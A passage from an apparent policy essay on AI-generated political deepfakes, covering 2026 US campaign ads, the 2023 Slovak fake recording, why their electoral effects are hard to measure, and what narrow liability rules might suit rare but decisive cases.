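None of these totals shows how many advertisements were deceptive, and some ads would be hard to classify. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity in which a lifelike James Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. The ad drew millions of online views. Most viewers surely knew that the Senate candidate hadn't filmed it, but some may have got a false idea of his positions. Angie Holan,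 who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people mistake parody for the real thing because they are busy and scrolling quickly.

The headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, is plausible for the whole campaign, but election results can't show what the advertisements did, because nobody knows what the margins would have been without them. Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. About 90% of the AI advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who lost badly, but a party that expects to lose may also take more risks with its advertising. The figures also include harmless visual effects, so they would be weak evidence about deceptive deepfakes even if the advertisements had clearly failed.

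In California's June primary, according to Los Angeles County's registrar, someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, write that election officials now fear fake evidence of this kind more than fake candidate advertisements. Experiments on candidates' popularity can't measure this harm, because a viewer may stop believing the result without changing her vote.

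### A convincing fake just before a close vote

The nearest real example is from Slovakia, where a fake recording circulated two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Slovak law bans campaigning just before an election, which made the recording harder to answer. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by about five percentage points. The recording would have had to change a great many votes to account for that whole margin, and there is no good way to find out how many it changed.

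A much smaller effect could decide a closer election. For example, one candidate might lead by 3,000 votes in a race with 1,000,000 voters. If a deepfake reaches 200,000 voters in the last two days and 1% of them switch from her to her opponent, she loses 2,000 votes and he gains 2,000, so he wins by 1,000. If she had led by 50,000, the same deepfake would not have changed who won.

An experiment would need tens of thousands of participants to detect that 1% change, and an incident database would record the deepfake like any other. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. It is somewhat better evidence that such cases are rare, because losing candidates have a strong motive to look for them.

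### What this implies for liability

An expensive duty aimed at the average deepfake is hard to justify on this evidence. The filter in the earlier example was worth its cost only if each deepfake it stopped would have done more than about $250 of harm, and most would probably have reached few people or persuaded almost no one. Cheap duties, such as marking files and checking caller ID, could be worth their cost even if the average deepfake did only a few dollars of harm, though the labeling experiments give reason not to expect too much from marks.

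Harm also depends heavily on how many voters see a deepfake. One that changes the vote of one viewer in a thousand would change 100 votes if 100,000 voters saw it, and probably none if 400 did. This strengthens the case for platforms to concentrate on the few clips that are spreading fast, which would also leave most satire alone.

Rules about voting information and the last days of a campaign suit the rare but serious case better than a year-round duty. Powers Gardner and Cleland recommend such rules, limited to people who know a claim is false and intend to deceive voters. A false polling date does harm without changing which candidate anyone prefers, so the small effects found in persuasion experiments are no reason to tolerate it.

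The right period isn't obvious, though. A rule that ended on election day would miss a fake video of ballot counting posted that night. California's AB 2839 continued for 60 days after the vote. The court found the law far too broad, but the extension past election day addressed a real problem. A narrower law could cover fabricated footage of voting and counting until officials certify the result. It should also leave candidates free to reply to deepfakes, unlike in Slovakia, where one spread during a period of enforced silence.
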